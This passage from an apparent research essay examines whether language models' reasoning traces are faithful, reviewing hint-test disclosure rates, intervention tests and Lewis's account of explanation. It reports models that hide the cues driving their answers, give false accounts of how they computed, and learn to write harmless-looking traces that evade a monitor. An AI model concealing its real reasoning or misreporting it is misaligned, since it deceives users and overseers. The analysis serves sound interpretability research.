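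In a language model, the backup may start working only because someone has edited the trace. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. They took 256 traces in a standard format and altered one number at a time. For example, they changed 511 to 611 in "511 + 30 =" and checked whether the model then wrote 641 or the original 541.

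On average, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time. Even when it just had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. These results seem to show that the written steps often don't affect the model's answer.

But Kang and colleagues then looked at attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens. For one of the additions, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time when its attention could adjust freely, and 73.3% of the time when the researchers forced it to use attention patterns recorded from unaltered problems. With patterns recorded from other altered problems, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention in place does not by itself explain the rise. The most likely explanation is that the model normally relies on the written number but draws on other information when the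 number looks wrong.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Forcing attention puts the model in an unusual state, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant. The task was also easy enough for the model to do without writing any steps, so backup pathways are more likely here than on a hard problem.

The more general problem is that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. Adding an arithmetic error to a trace, or replacing its reasoning with an ellipsis, shows how the model responds to damaged text. Mediation analysis partly avoids this because the model wrote both traces. But two of the four combinations in the table above still pair a trace with a prompt it did not come from. For example, trace 1 cites the consultant, so putting it after the prompt without the note would reintroduce the consultant's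 opinion.

If altering a step changes the answer, that is fairly good evidence that the model can use the step, but an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model did not use it. A deletion test is more convincing if it also removes likely backups for the step, and if a different kind of intervention gives the same result.

### Two false or mixed reports

Barez and colleagues describe a case from research by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. They found that the model combined features that calculate with others that work like a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

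The model gave this account after the answer, so the account can only be a report, not a cause. Barez and colleagues list the case among failures of completeness and describe such accounts as "lossy, not false", which seems too generous. If the model had said only that it added the two numbers, its account would have been incomplete. But it said that it carried a one, which is a false claim about its method if it did not do so. The account is still right that the answer depended on both numbers.

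In silent error correction, a model makes a mistake in its trace and later continues as if it had not. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right triangle whose legs are 5 cm and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter might work out the third side as 16 cm, then write that it is adding the "hypotenuse length of 13" and correctly answer 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so something the trace does not mention must have supplied the 13.

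Such a trace may be right about the last addition and wrong about where one of the numbers came from. Its reader can at least see the contradiction between 16 and 13 in the text, which someone reading Haiku's account of carrying cannot. A model can also continue from an error in a way that makes it harder to notice. When Kang and colleagues planted errors and let the model continue, it explicitly corrected them in 44 of the 60 traces they checked by hand. In 8 it gave the right answer without stating that it had ignored its own steps. In 6 it added a step that made the error look deliberate. In one trace, where the planted error had changed the 100 in 252 + 175 to 500, the model continued with "252 + 500 − 325", which equals the correct answer, 427.

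### How to grade a mixed trace

Lewis says that "false is false", but that a false account of a causal history may be more or less close to the truth. He suggests three ways to judge how close it is. The first is how many of its claims are true, if it divides naturally into separate claims. The second is how many of its important consequences are true. The third is how closely the actual world resembles the world as it would be if the account were true.

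Counting true claims works only if there is a natural way to separate the claims. The mixed trace cites the kidney result and the patient's age, and one of these two claims is true. If it had listed two abnormal kidney measurements separately, and both had been causes, two of its three claims would be true, but the doctor would have learned little more.

When we judge a trace by its consequences, the result depends on what the doctor wants to know. The mixed trace correctly implies that C would be much less probable if the kidney result were normal, but wrongly implies that C would also be much less probable if the patient's age were different. The error about age would matter more to a doctor about to use the model on a series of kidney disease patients of different ages than to a doctor with only one patient.

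Lewis is doubtful about any general measure. He notes that some plausible analyses of closeness to truth "have failed disastrously" and that others conflict. He also thinks it is probably a mistake to combine closeness to truth and strength (how much an account rules out) into a single virtue. The table shows why for five possible traces, treating everything cited in a trace as a claimed cause.

| What the trace cites | Real causes cited, out of 2 | Non-causes cited, out of 1 | Hypotheses left open, out of 8 | Is the true one among them? |
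|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney result and note (trace 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Kidney result (trace 2) | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Age (trace 3) | 0 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Kidney result and age | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Kidney result, note and age | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |

Adding the age to trace 2 makes it stronger, since it leaves two hypotheses open instead of four, but it rules out the true one. The trace that cites all three is stronger still and also false. Yet a doctor might reasonably prefer it to trace 2, because it reveals the consultant's influence and is wrong only about the age. Anyone designing a single faithfulness score would have to decide how many omissions are as bad as one false claim, and there is no general answer to that.

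Keeping the two counts separate is better. Siegel and colleagues do something similar across many explanations, reporting how often a model mentions words that changed its answer and, separately, how often it mentions words that did not. Even separate counts give every cause the same weight, regardless of how much it affected the answer or how much the reader needs to know about it.

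## How often are traces true but incomplete, rather than false?

Most evidence on this question comes from hint tests, in which researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the cued answer, they check whether its trace mentions the cue. The disclosure rate is the share of these switches where the trace mentions the cue.

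The consultant's note in the drug case could be the cue. Suppose the model answers A without the note and C with it. Trace 1, which cites the note and the kidney result, would count as a disclosure. Traces 2 and 3 would count as failures, although trace 2 correctly names the kidney result as a cause and trace 3 wrongly names the patient's age. So a disclosure rate shows how often traces leave out the cue, but not how many of those traces are otherwise true.

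### Disclosure rates since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was that the correct option in the prompt's example questions was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The traces never mentioned the pattern. When it led a model to a wrong answer, the model wrote a detailed argument for that answer.

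Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of cue to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. When the models switched their answers to match the cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions.

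Rates for more recent models are higher, but they vary a lot. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using the same six types of cue with more explicit wording. Across 498 questions, the models switched 10,276 times to the cued answer, which was always wrong. The disclosure rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of the disclosure rate.

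Young measured disclosure in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the cue to reach its answer. In the second, software searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three models judged only the traces that had none. The results for the five cues that added text to the prompt were:

| Cue | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure according to phrase search and panel |
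|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags in the prompt contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone stole this answer from the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the cue most like the consultant's note, and the two methods' results differ most on it. This is probably because many traces mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. Suppose a trace includes the professor's preference for B, then a statement that the model will work the problem out independently, then an argument for B. If the professor's opinion decided the answer, the trace is more than incomplete, because it mentions the cause but wrongly implies that it had no effect.

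A model has no single disclosure rate, because the rate depends heavily on the choice of cue and judge. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the test by Chen and colleagues, 74.8% in Young's and 59% in a third test cited by Barez and colleagues. Young suggests that his figure is higher because his cues were more explicit, his definition of disclosure was broader and the model may have been updated. He also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

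In most hint tests the cue is in the user's message, but a medical assistant might find the consultant's opinion in an email or patient record it looks up. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared these situations in 15 open-weight models. It used questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and added a cue showing which side the user favoured. The cue was either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. It either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from material such as the user's browsing history.

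Gema and colleagues counted a model as disclosing the cue only if it wrote in its trace that it intended to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Every model disclosed the cue less often when it came through a tool rather than a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. These results suggest that ordinary hint tests, which put explicit cues in the user's message, may overstate how often a model would disclose something it found for itself.

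However, the design gives weaker evidence that the cue caused each answer. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had not taken a firm position without the cue. But there were only two sides, so some answers probably matched the user's preference by coincidence. In those cases, a trace that does not mention the preference has not left out a cause.

A change of answer doesn't prove that the cue had an effect either, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) took problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint towards the correct answer, and collected cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When given the original prompt once more, without the hint, the model solved 59% of those problems, so the hint may have made little difference in some of these cases. The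 difficulty should be smaller when the cue points to a wrong answer, as in Young's study, since a model is less likely to reach that answer unprompted.

The rate also depends on which traces are counted. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), 75.0% of all Claude Sonnet 4 traces and 13.0% of all GPT-4o traces acknowledged a biasing cue, although the cues misled the two models about equally often. The 75.0% includes many cues that had no effect, so it does not estimate how often Claude's traces acknowledge a cue that changed its answer. When the cue turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the rates were 55.6% for Claude and 21.1% for GPT-4o, but these figures are very uncertain because there were only 18 such cases for Claude and 19 for GPT-4o.

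Disclosure in the trace may not help users who see only the final answer. Young searched the traces and final answers for words related to the cue, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword search is a crude measure, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself.

### What else is in the traces that omit the cue

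To find out whether traces that omit a cue are otherwise true, someone has to test the claims they do make. Zaman and Srivastava partly did this. They began with three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and three sets of multi-step questions. ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA cover school science, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions on general knowledge.

They used three types of cue. The Professor cue is a statement that a Stanford professor favours an answer. The Metadata cue gives the answer in data tags. In the Black Squares cue, black squares mark the correct answers to some example questions and the cued answer to the real question.

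For every combination of model, question set and cue, the trace did not disclose the cue in roughly 80% or more of the switches, and in nearly all of them for Metadata and Black Squares. Zaman and Srivastava then repeated the test on two of the question sets with larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B. The omission rate was again high, though it fell to about 65% in one case.

They next ran two of the tests described in the previous section on the traces that omitted the cue. One test replaces the whole trace with an ellipsis, and the other makes the model unlearn one step at a time. A trace passes if the answer changes. The results below are for the Professor cue on ARC-Easy. The totals differ because neither test could use every trace.

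| Model | Traces that passed the ellipsis test | Traces that passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 44 of 78 (56%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

Other combinations gave very different results. On StrategyQA with the same cue, none of Gemma's 83 traces passed either test. With the Metadata cue, almost none of the larger models' traces passed the ellipsis test, except for Qwen's on OpenbookQA.

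Passing the ellipsis test shows that the trace affected the answer, but not that the trace is true. The unlearning test is closer to what Lewis's view requires, because it checks whether the model relied on what a step expresses. But Zaman and Srivastava count a whole trace as faithful if at least one step passes. A trace that cited the kidney result and the patient's age could pass because of the kidney result, even if its claim about the age was false.

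The unlearning test also applies only when the model would have given the same answer without a trace, so it excludes the cases where the trace mattered most. For Llama-3-8B, many traces were empty or meaningless, which left only 28 of 318 to test. The results are good evidence that many traces that omit a cue still have some value as explanations, but much weaker evidence that those traces contain nothing false.

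### How much of the cue's influence runs through the trace

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a cue's direct effect on the answer as typical of unfaithful reasoning. In its leading example, a misleading hint changes the answer while the trace stays nearly the same, which suggests that the hint influenced the answer directly rather than through the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects using only traces that did not disclose the cue. With the Professor cue, the indirect effect on the probability of the cued answer was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two of the question sets, while the direct effect was larger for Gemma on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the Metadata cue, which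 gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the Black Squares cue.

In some cases, the traces worked mainly by making the other options less probable. But for Qwen-3-32B with the Metadata cue, the indirect effects were negative, so the traces it wrote with the cue in view made the cued answer less probable.

These results show that a cue's influence can pass through a trace even if the trace doesn't mention the cue. But the direct effects were often substantial too, so some of the influence does bypass the trace.

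An indirect effect also doesn't show that the trace is true. Zaman and Srivastava give examples of how traces changed after they added a cue, and some of the new traces contain factual errors. Another stretches the meaning of a term, treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be unobstructed. Yet another skips options that the model had considered without the cue. Only this last example is much like trace 2, which leaves out the note but states nothing false.

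Barez and colleagues describe a more extreme case from research by Lindsey and colleagues. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value of 0.8. Adding a mention of the hint would not be enough to correct this trace, because the derivation would still present 0.8 as a step that led to the answer, rather than as a value derived from it.

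### Would more attempts produce a disclosure?

Zaman and Srivastava also argue from repeated sampling. If a trace omits the cue only because any short account has to leave things out, then some other attempt at the same question should mention it. They generated 128 responses to each question. Let n be the number that gave the cued answer, and c the number of those whose traces disclosed the cue. Their measure is

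$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k responses, drawn at random from the n, all fail to disclose the cue. So faithful@k is the chance that at least one of them discloses it.

With the Professor cue, Gemma's average was close to 0.9 at k = 16. The other two small models also improved as k grew but stayed below 0.5. With the Metadata and Black Squares cues, the small models' scores barely changed as k grew. Qwen-3-32B improved with all three cues, most of all with the Professor cue. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, and say that the steady rise would not occur if the models were faithful only at random.

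The rise can't support that conclusion, because faithful@k increases with k whenever any response discloses the cue. Suppose that 20 responses give the cued answer and 2 of them disclose it. The formula then reduces to

$$1 - \frac{(20-k)(19-k)}{20 \times 19},$$

which is 0.10 at k = 1, 0.45 at k = 5 and 0.97 at k = 16. The other 18 traces could be true but incomplete, like trace 2, or false, like trace 3. The curve would be the same.

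The differences between cues are more informative. A flat curve near zero means the model almost never discloses that cue. When the model does disclose it, the steepness of the curve shows how widely the disclosures are spread across questions. Suppose the model discloses the cue in 20% of all its responses. If it has a 20% chance of disclosing the cue on each attempt at every question, the chance of at least one disclosure in 16 attempts is about 0.97. If it always discloses the cue on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest, the chance across all questions stays at 0.20.

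Gemma's steep rise therefore suggests that, on most questions, it sometimes discloses the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models treat a person's recommendation, but not black squares, as worth acknowledging. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle whether the traces that omit the cue are true. They read the flat curve for Black Squares as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness, but that cue's influence ran mostly through the trace, and many of the traces that omitted it passed the ellipsis test.

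Reading a single trace is the k = 1 case. In the example with 20 responses, nine out of ten people who read one trace would see nothing about the cue. A doctor who ran the drug prompt 16 times would have a much better chance of learning that the note mattered, which is a reason to run it more than once. But each run produces a different answer with its own causal history, so a disclosure in one trace is evidence about another run only to the extent that the two answers came about in similar ways.

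The measure also depends on detecting disclosures reliably, and Zaman and Srivastava's judge, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, detected them poorly. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand on 100 cases. It was right in 80, but high accuracy is easy to reach when most traces disclose nothing. Its precision was 36%, so most of the traces it counted as disclosing the cue did not disclose it. Its recall was 31%, so it missed more than two thirds of the real disclosures.

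The judge also counted 11% of the traces that omitted the cue as disclosures. Even if no trace disclosed anything, independent errors at that rate would produce a score of 1 − 0.89¹⁶, or about 0.845, with 16 attempts. Some curves stayed flat, so the errors can't have been that frequent and independent everywhere, but they could have inflated other curves. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the cue and got similar results, which makes those findings more secure but doesn't correct faithful@k.

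They also acknowledge that they cannot tell two kinds of omission apart. In the first, the model reaches its answer by several routes, only one of which uses the cue, and the trace describes one of the others. In the second, the model uses a single route that depends on the cue, and the trace omits the cue.

If the kidney result and the note both lead the model to C, a trace that cites only the kidney result is true but incomplete. If only the note leads the model to C, the same trace is false as an explanation, because the kidney result had no influence. If researchers can't tell these cases apart, they can't say how often a trace that omits a cue is incomplete rather than false.

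### Hidden influences and false claims in the same explanation

*Walk the Talk?* comes closer to answering the question, because its method tests both the factors an explanation cites and those it leaves out. The researchers had GPT-4o list the main factors in a question and write new versions, each with one factor removed or changed. They collected 50 responses to each version. They then estimated how much each factor affected the model's answers and how often the explanations implied that it had.

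In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

A question about two volunteers at a bake sale shows the difference between an incomplete explanation and a false one. A low-income man was asking for help with measurements, while a rich man was double-checking the oven temperature. The model had to say which man was generally incompetent, or that the question did not give enough information to tell. In the table, an effect of zero means that changing the factor did not change the model's answers, and a mention rate of 1.00 means that every explanation implied that the factor influenced the answer.

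| Model | Effect of the men's tasks | Mention rate for tasks | Effect of their wealth | Mention rate for wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

GPT-3.5's explanations are like trace 2. They cite the men's tasks but leave out their wealth, though both affected the answer. GPT-4o's explanations are more like trace 3. They always cite the tasks, which had almost no effect on the answer, and never mention wealth, which had a large effect. Both models would fail a test based only on whether their explanations mention wealth.

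GPT-4o's explanations concealed a bias that was more complex than prejudice against the poor. The model nearly always answered that the question was undetermined, but when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who was asking for help. The researchers suggest that safety training had made the model avoid judgements about people of different social backgrounds, and that its explanations omitted this and cited only the ambiguity of the men's actions.

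The second task used questions from medical licensing exams. In one, a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder has collapsed at cheerleading practice, and the model must choose her long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival at hospital had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10.

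It is hard to say whether the claims about vital signs and refusal are false or just overemphasized, because both factors had some effect and Lewis gives no threshold for how large an effect has to be to count. The measured effects may also be too low, since removing a factor that matters can make little difference if the rest of the case points the same way.

The researchers summarize each model's results as a correlation between effects and mention rates. On the social questions it was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. These scores combine omissions with false claims. The researchers note that despite its higher score on the social questions, GPT-3.5 more often concealed social bias, which may be the more harmful failure.

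Each task had only 30 questions, and the margins of error are wide. For Claude's medical explanations, the plausible range is 0.01 to 0.59. The models predate the current generation of reasoning models, and some of the counterfactual questions that GPT-4o wrote contained errors. So the study shows that both kinds of failure occur, sometimes in the same explanation, but neither it nor the other experiments above show how common each is in current models.

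### Is it normal for an explanation to leave things out?

Without that figure, much of the dispute is about how to judge traces that omit a cause. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that human decisions also depend on a huge number of factors. People are unaware of some of them, and listing the rest could take an enormous amount of text. We don't expect a person's explanation to include them all, so the essay questions whether we should expect a language model's to.

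The essay also compares reading a trace with other ways of studying what happens inside a model, which researchers use even though the results are also partial and sometimes misleading. However, its author expects traces to be unfaithful when training gives a model a reason to conceal its reasoning. He later added a note saying that his account of the experiment by Turpin and colleagues was confused, but he did not think this affected his main conclusions.

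Zaman and Srivastava similarly think that a hint test is useful for checking whether a model reports a known influence, but that it prioritizes that influence over everything else the trace might accurately describe.

The comparison with people shows that leaving out some causes doesn't by itself disqualify an explanation, as Lewis would accept. But it doesn't show that every omission is acceptable. If a doctor prescribed drug C mainly because a senior colleague favoured it, and then wrote only the kidney result in the patient's notes, other doctors could reasonably object, even though all explanations are incomplete. The comparison also doesn't justify explanations like GPT-4o's, which cited something that had almost no effect.

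Barez and colleagues call traces that omit a hidden shortcut "lossy, not false", and think they can be useful after further checks. But when a cue biases the model and the trace gives other reasons, they call the trace "actively misleading" because it describes a decision process the model did not use. That fits the trigonometry example, but it is too strong to apply to every trace that omits a cue, because the stated reasons may also have influenced the answer, as the kidney result did in trace 2.

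In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount is dangerous. They also give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people.

First, in critical fields, we can check what people tell us against other evidence, such as official documents and professional licences. People often rely on a model's trace without any comparable check. This is a good reason not to rely on the trace alone, but better checking would address the concern without any change to the trace.

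Barez and colleagues' second reason is that people are not normally trained to keep their real thoughts separate from what they say, whereas developers can train a model to do this, even by accident. They cite research in which rewarding a model for traces that looked acceptable to a monitor taught it to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out harmful strategies. This is probably the strongest of the three reasons, because it is a specific cause for suspicion that doesn't apply to most human explanations. The forum essay makes nearly the same exception. How much this reason matters for a particular model depends on how its developers trained it.

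The third reason is that inspecting a model's activations doesn't raise the legal and moral objections that inspecting a person's thoughts would. Barez and colleagues infer that making traces match the underlying computation is a feasible technical goal. But they also say that the most detailed methods for inspecting activations are often hard to apply to large models, and that less demanding methods give only rough or correlational results. So for now, if a trace omits an important cause, its reader will usually have no practical way to find that cause by looking inside the model.

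## Does Lewis's standard let misleadingly selective traces pass?

Trace 2 passes Lewis's test because it correctly cites the kidney result, although it leaves out the consultant's note. Someone might take this as a reason to reject the test, and could argue as follows:

1. Any true information about the causal history of an answer explains that answer.
2. Trace 2 gives some true information about the causal history of answer C.
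3. Trace 2 hides the decisive cause of answer C, which is the consultant's note.
4. A standard that passes a trace like this cannot serve as a test of faithfulness.

The conclusion is that Lewis's standard cannot serve as a test of faithfulness. Premise 2 is true by stipulation in the example, but the other three premises need closer examination.

People who separate faithfulness from completeness, as Zaman and Srivastava do, might reject premise 4 because they could call trace 2 faithful but incomplete. The standard would still be too low for them. If a single true claim is enough to pass, then the mixed trace, which cites the kidney result and the patient's age, passes even though it is wrong about the age. So both camps have a reason to accept the conclusion.

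### Earlier versions of the complaint

Philosophers made similar complaints long before reasoning traces existed. Lipton begins *Making a Difference* by observing that people explain effects by citing causes, "but not any cause will do". A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but normally only the spark explains it. By Lewis's test, mentioning either one gives explanatory information.

The trouble Lewis's theory has with background conditions, such as a smoker's lungs, gets worse with absences, which he also counts as causes. Baltimore (2011) reports an example from the philosopher Peter Menzies. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant in hot weather and it dies. It would have lived if the gardener had watered it, but it would also have lived if anyone else had. Menzies thinks it absurd to say that everyone's failure to water the plant killed it. If those failures did kill it, then on Lewis's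 account of explanation, mentioning that a stranger who was abroad at the time didn't water the plant would help explain its death.

Some statements that pass Lewis's test don't name a cause. One of Skow's examples is that a gas is at 60°C because any other temperature would violate the ideal gas law. The statement passes because the gas's temperature would have had different causes if the law had been false.

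Reasoning traces could include equally unhelpful truths. The model would not have answered C if the prompt had not offered C as an option or had mentioned a severe allergy to the drug. A trace that gave as the reason for the answer that C was an option, or that no such allergy was mentioned, would pass the test but be of little use to the doctor.

Even an important cause can make a poor explanation. Kinney, in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, discusses an example from Benjamin Eva and Reuben Stern. Ettie misses a football match and asks her father why their team lost. He says they were fifty points behind at the start of the fourth quarter. This made defeat very likely, but Ettie still wants to know why they lost. She is satisfied only when he tells her that the best player was injured in the opening minutes.

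The sentence "C is therefore the best choice", near the end of a trace, would be much like the father's first reply. A model that has written it will almost certainly answer C, but a reader learns very little from it about why the model chose C.

The complaint about trace 2 is that it leaves out the note, which is not quite any of these faults. The kidney result is neither trivial nor remote, and a kidney specialist might find it the most interesting thing about the case. The objection therefore needs a reason why the trace should have included the note in particular.

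### What makes a cause decisive?

According to premise 3, the note was "the decisive cause". But Answer C depended on both the note and the kidney result, and Lewis's account gives no basis for ranking one above the other.

The simplest way to rank them is by the size of their effects. The note then comes first, with a drop of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the kidney result. This ranking would have to come from outside Lewis's theory. Goh (2020) argues that even Lewis's final theory of causation does not properly account for degrees of causation.

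The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the cause, and no choice of replacement is neutral. The figure of 0.75 compares the note with no note. A note recommending drug B might have lowered the probability of C further, and a slightly less abnormal kidney result might have barely lowered it.

If someone removed C from the list of options, C's probability would presumably fall from 0.85 to about zero, which is a larger effect than the note has. Even so, nobody would call the list of options the decisive cause, so ranking causes by effect only works after someone has decided which ones are worth ranking.

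Kinney proposes a measure of explanatory power based on the probability of the effect if someone intervenes to bring about the cause, the probability of the effect without that intervention, and the number of causal steps between the two. Other things being equal, a cause scores higher the more probable it makes the effect and the further back it lies. Kinney proves that only one family of functions satisfies these two conditions and a few formal ones.

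Such a measure could rank the injury above the fifty-point deficit. But the number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the causal history. The measure also wouldn't help much with the drug case, since the note and the kidney result are both in the prompt, at about the same distance from the answer.

We could instead call a cause decisive if it is abnormal, or if someone could do something about it. Lewis says that "the cause" may also mean the most remarkable part of the history, or the least obvious part that anyone could discover. These descriptions don't all pick out the same cause of answer C. The kidney result is abnormal in the ordinary medical sense, whereas a consultant's opinion might be routine in prompts at this hospital. But the consultant's note is easier to do something about, because the doctor can delete it but can't repair the kidney. The note may also be less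 obvious to a reader who expects a medical model to rely on test results.

Lipton borrows an example of this kind from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while a World Health Organization official may cite the government's failure to store enough food, and neither is mistaken.

Lipton suggests that the peasant and the official are asking different questions. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why it is in India rather than in other countries. People's interests determine which question they ask, but the facts determine which causes answer it.

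This gives the most useful meaning of "decisive". A decisive cause makes the difference between the answer the model gave and the one the reader expected. But then premise 3 is incomplete, because the note may be decisive for one question about answer C and not for another.

### Seven ways to explain badly

Lewis can also reply that it doesn't take much to pass his test. Besides leaving open what deserves to be called an explanation, he lists seven ways in which an attempt to explain something can be unsatisfactory:

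1. The information is false.
2. The information is true, but there isn't much of it, or the possibilities it leaves open are too different from one another.
3. The information is true, but the explainer had no good reason to believe it.
4. The recipient already knew it.
5. It isn't the sort of information the recipient most wants.
6. The recipient can't easily absorb it, because there is too much of it or it is badly organized, or doesn't believe it because the explainer gives no good reason to.
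7. The recipient starts with a false belief about the causal history, and the explainer fails to correct it.

Lewis says the faults in this list are not specific to explanation and could spoil an account of any large, complicated structure, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network. He also rejects some requirements other philosophers have proposed, such as that a good explanation should show that the event was likely or came about through familiar processes. He thinks an explanation should show these things only if they are true.

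Trace 2 isn't false, and it needn't be hard to follow. It may still tell nothing new to a doctor who entered the kidney result and expected the model to use it. It is harder to say whether a model has good reason to believe what it writes. But a trace can match the real causes by luck, and then it is a poor guide to what the model will do with the next patient.

Three of the faults clearly apply, at least for some readers. Most obviously, trace 2 gives too little information, since it leaves open whether the note had any effect.

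It may also be about the wrong part of the causal history. Suppose the doctor consulted the model to get an opinion independent of the consultant's. The doctor then needs to know whether the note influenced the answer. The model could add a page of true statements about how the kidney result affected its choice without telling the doctor this.

Finally, trace 2 can leave uncorrected a false belief that the doctor held before reading it, such as the assumption that the model would go by the medical facts alone. Lewis compares philosophers' extra requirements to the demands of someone who wants every explanation to reveal a CIA plot. If the CIA had nothing to do with an event, a good explanation should tell this person so. The doctor instead needs to hear about an influence that did exist. A trace can also create a false belief by what it leaves out, but that is a different problem from failing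 to correct one.

So Lewis can say that trace 2 gives some explanatory information but is still a bad explanation for this doctor. He gives no rule for weighing one fault against another, so a critic might complain that this moves all the difficult questions from the definition to the list of faults. That is true, but how much a fault matters depends on the reader. A kidney specialist who already knew about the note might find nothing missing from trace 2.

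### Why more information is not enough

It might seem simpler to keep Lewis's test and raise the threshold, so that a trace passes only if it rules out a large share of the hypotheses. But consider two true statements about the three possible causes of answer C:

| Statement | Hypotheses it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The kidney result was a cause and the age was not | Kidney result and note; kidney result alone |
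| The kidney result and the note were both causes | Kidney result and note; kidney result, note and age |

Each statement rules out six of the eight hypotheses, so by this count they are equally informative. But only the second reveals that the note had any influence, so a doctor who learned only the first couldn't tell whether the model was following a colleague.

Lewis's remark about possibilities that are too different from one another doesn't distinguish the two statements either, because the remaining hypotheses in each row differ in a single factor. The difference in the first row matters more to the doctor because of the doctor's interests, not because the hypotheses are more different from one another.

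Lewis says that the amount excluded should be judged by "some suitable measure", which need not be a simple count. We could instead weight the hypotheses by how probable the reader thinks they are. In information theory, learning something to which you gave probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits of information. Suppose the doctor already knows that the kidney result was a cause, thinks there is an 80% chance that the age was one, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the note was one. Then "the age was not a cause" and "the note was a cause" both have probability 0.2, and each provides

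$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.2} \approx 2.32 \text{ bits}.$$

The two facts surprise the doctor equally, so this measure scores them the same. But one is more important, because only it shows that the model's opinion isn't independent of the consultant's.

The problem gets worse with more factors. A prompt with 20 possible causes gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 complete hypotheses. A trace that correctly classified 19 of them as causes or non-causes would rule out all but two of those hypotheses. It would get an almost perfect score even if the factor it omitted was the consultant's note, the one thing the doctor needed to know about.

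### Contrastive questions

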